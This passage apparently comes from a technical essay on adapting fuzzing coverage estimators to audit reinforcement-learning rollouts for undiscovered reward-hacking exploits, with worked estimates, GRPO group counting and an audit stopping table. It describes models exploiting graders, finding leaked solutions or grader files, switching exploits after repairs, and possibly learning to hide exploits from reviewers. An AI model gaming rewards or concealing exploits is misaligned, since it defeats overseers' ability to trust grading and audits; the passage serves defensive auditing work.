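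Estimation remained difficult for adaptive searches. One method, Reset, counts singletons only since the search last changed. Its estimates were typically too low by a factor of 100 to almost 200,000, depending on the program. The printed formula divides these recent singletons by all inputs since the start, which would by itself make the estimate too low. Another method makes a separate estimate for each saved input and combines them. Even with Lee and Böhme's correction, its estimates were typically too high by a factor of 2 to 700.

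For a decision to stop testing, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, which waste testing time, because underestimates make a program look safer than it is.

### A bound for software users, and defects behind other defects

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to people who try out software before its release. If *s* defects appear exactly once in *n* reports, they treat *s*/*n* as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect that testing missed. They suppose that every defect seen once comes from an endless supply of extremely rare defects. Some are more common defects that happened to appear only once, so the formula tends to overstate the risk.

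The estimate *s*/*n* is an upper bound only on average. The authors simulated a program with 20 defects, each responsible for 5% of reports. With 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%. A team that used *s*/*n* as a safety limit after a small sample would set the limit too low almost half the time. Larger samples don't add much margin, because the estimate exceeds the true value by an average of at most 1/*n*, the weight of one singleton. The authors suggest adding an allowance for sampling error. They tested the bound only on simulated data.

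They also consider defects that nobody can reach yet. For example, a crash on a program's second screen hides any defect on the third until someone fixes the crash. They argue that users must get past the first defect to reach the second. If the first is also undiscovered, the missing mass already includes everyone who would run into it, so the hidden defect adds nothing to the total.

This reasoning doesn't cover a flaw hidden behind one that the team has already found. Suppose that 800 of the 40,000 rollouts (2%) use a well-known exploit, which adds nothing to the estimate of 0.0125% because it is not a singleton. After the team repairs it, the model has to try something else on those tasks, and it may find a flaw that it hadn't reached while the easy exploit worked. In the worst case, the same 2% of rollouts would show a new kind of exploit, or about 1,000 of the next 50,000 rollouts instead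 of six.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe each estimate as a snapshot of the software's current state. Models often move to another exploit after a training task is repaired, so a team needs a new estimate after every repair that affects many rollouts.

### Why reinforcement learning strains the method

Reinforcement learning resembles adaptive search, except that the model changes. The fuzzing studies did not measure the resulting bias in training runs, but there is good reason to expect it.

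Reward makes a new exploit more common before reviewers have seen it. Suppose the next 50,000 rollouts come from 50 training steps of 1,000 rollouts each. A new exploit appears once at step 10, and its frequency then grows by 10% per step. By step 50, it will have appeared in about 490 rollouts. The estimate of six in 50,000 was based on the model staying the same, so a single rewarded exploit could make it far too low.

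An exploit can also become more likely before it first appears. A model that earns reward by searching for leaked solutions may get better at exploring its environment, which could lead it to the grader's files. The earlier rollouts came from a model that was less likely to look there, so pooling them with recent ones dilutes the evidence of the change. The pooled estimate can also be too high if it includes rare exploits that early checkpoints tried but the current model no longer does.

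The rollouts are not independent either. In GRPO, an exploit that works on only one task may appear three times in one group of attempts and never again. It would not count as a singleton, although the team discovered it through a single choice of task. A better unit is the group. With 16 attempts per task, 40,000 rollouts form 2,500 groups. If 12 groups contain an exploit found in no other group, the estimate is:

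$$\frac{12}{2{,}500} = 0.48\%$$

About 15 of the next 3,125 groups (50,000 rollouts) would then contain a new kind. This calculation uses Lee and Böhme's correction, with groups in place of inputs.

The estimate also depends on how tasks are chosen. If training switches to a different set of environments, the old rollouts provide little evidence about flaws in the new ones. An estimate therefore applies to one checkpoint, one version of the tasks and one way of choosing among them.

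### Recalculating the estimate in each audit round

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues describe stopping a fuzzing test when it reaches new code too slowly, for example when it covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. An audit team can similarly set a limit on how often the model may meet an unknown exploit, and stop auditing once the estimated rate falls below it.

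To follow the changing model, the team should use only the latest round's rollouts in the calculation. It counts the exploits that appear exactly once in that round and never appeared in an earlier one, then divides by the number of rollouts in the round. Suppose the team accepts a 95% upper bound of ten rollouts in 50,000. To keep the example simple, each rollout here is an independent attempt at a different task:

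| Round | Rollouts checked | New kinds seen once | Estimate per 50,000 | Upper bound per 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4, after repairs to shared graders | 50,000 | 12 | 12 | 19 |

The upper bound meets the limit in rounds 2 and 3. Waiting for two such rounds in a row reduces the risk of stopping because of one lucky result. After round 3, the team could move most of its reviewers to other work and check a small random sample of rollouts. The repairs before round 4 make the earlier estimates out of date, so the team returns to a full check and finds that the risk has risen.

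To show that fewer than one rollout in 100,000 would contain a new exploit, the team would have to check 300,000 rollouts without finding any new singletons, and the model might change considerably in that time.

The team can also use each round to check the previous estimate. After round 1, the team expects about six of the next 50,000 rollouts to show exploits that were absent from round 1. If it finds 60, the model or the tasks have probably changed too much for the estimate to be useful, and the team should shorten its rounds. Lee and Böhme judged their estimators in a similar way, by counting how many later inputs reached new code.

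A falling estimate may mean that the model is running out of new ways to exploit the tasks, or that it is repeating one it has already used. If every rollout used the same exploit, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be zero, even though all the rewards were false accepts. The team therefore has to track the frequency of known exploits separately. The estimate also falls if reviewers become less attentive or the model learns to hide its exploits. Planting a few rollouts with known exploits can help detect a drop in reviewers' attention.

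The estimate often rises after a repair, a new set of tasks or an improvement in the model's abilities. It can also rise because the audit has improved, since a better monitor detects exploits that the old one missed. To tell which, the team can run the new monitor on rollouts from the previous round. If the same exploits turn up there, the earlier estimate was too low. If they don't, the model has probably started doing something new, and the team has reason to review the rollouts that contain the exploits before training continues.
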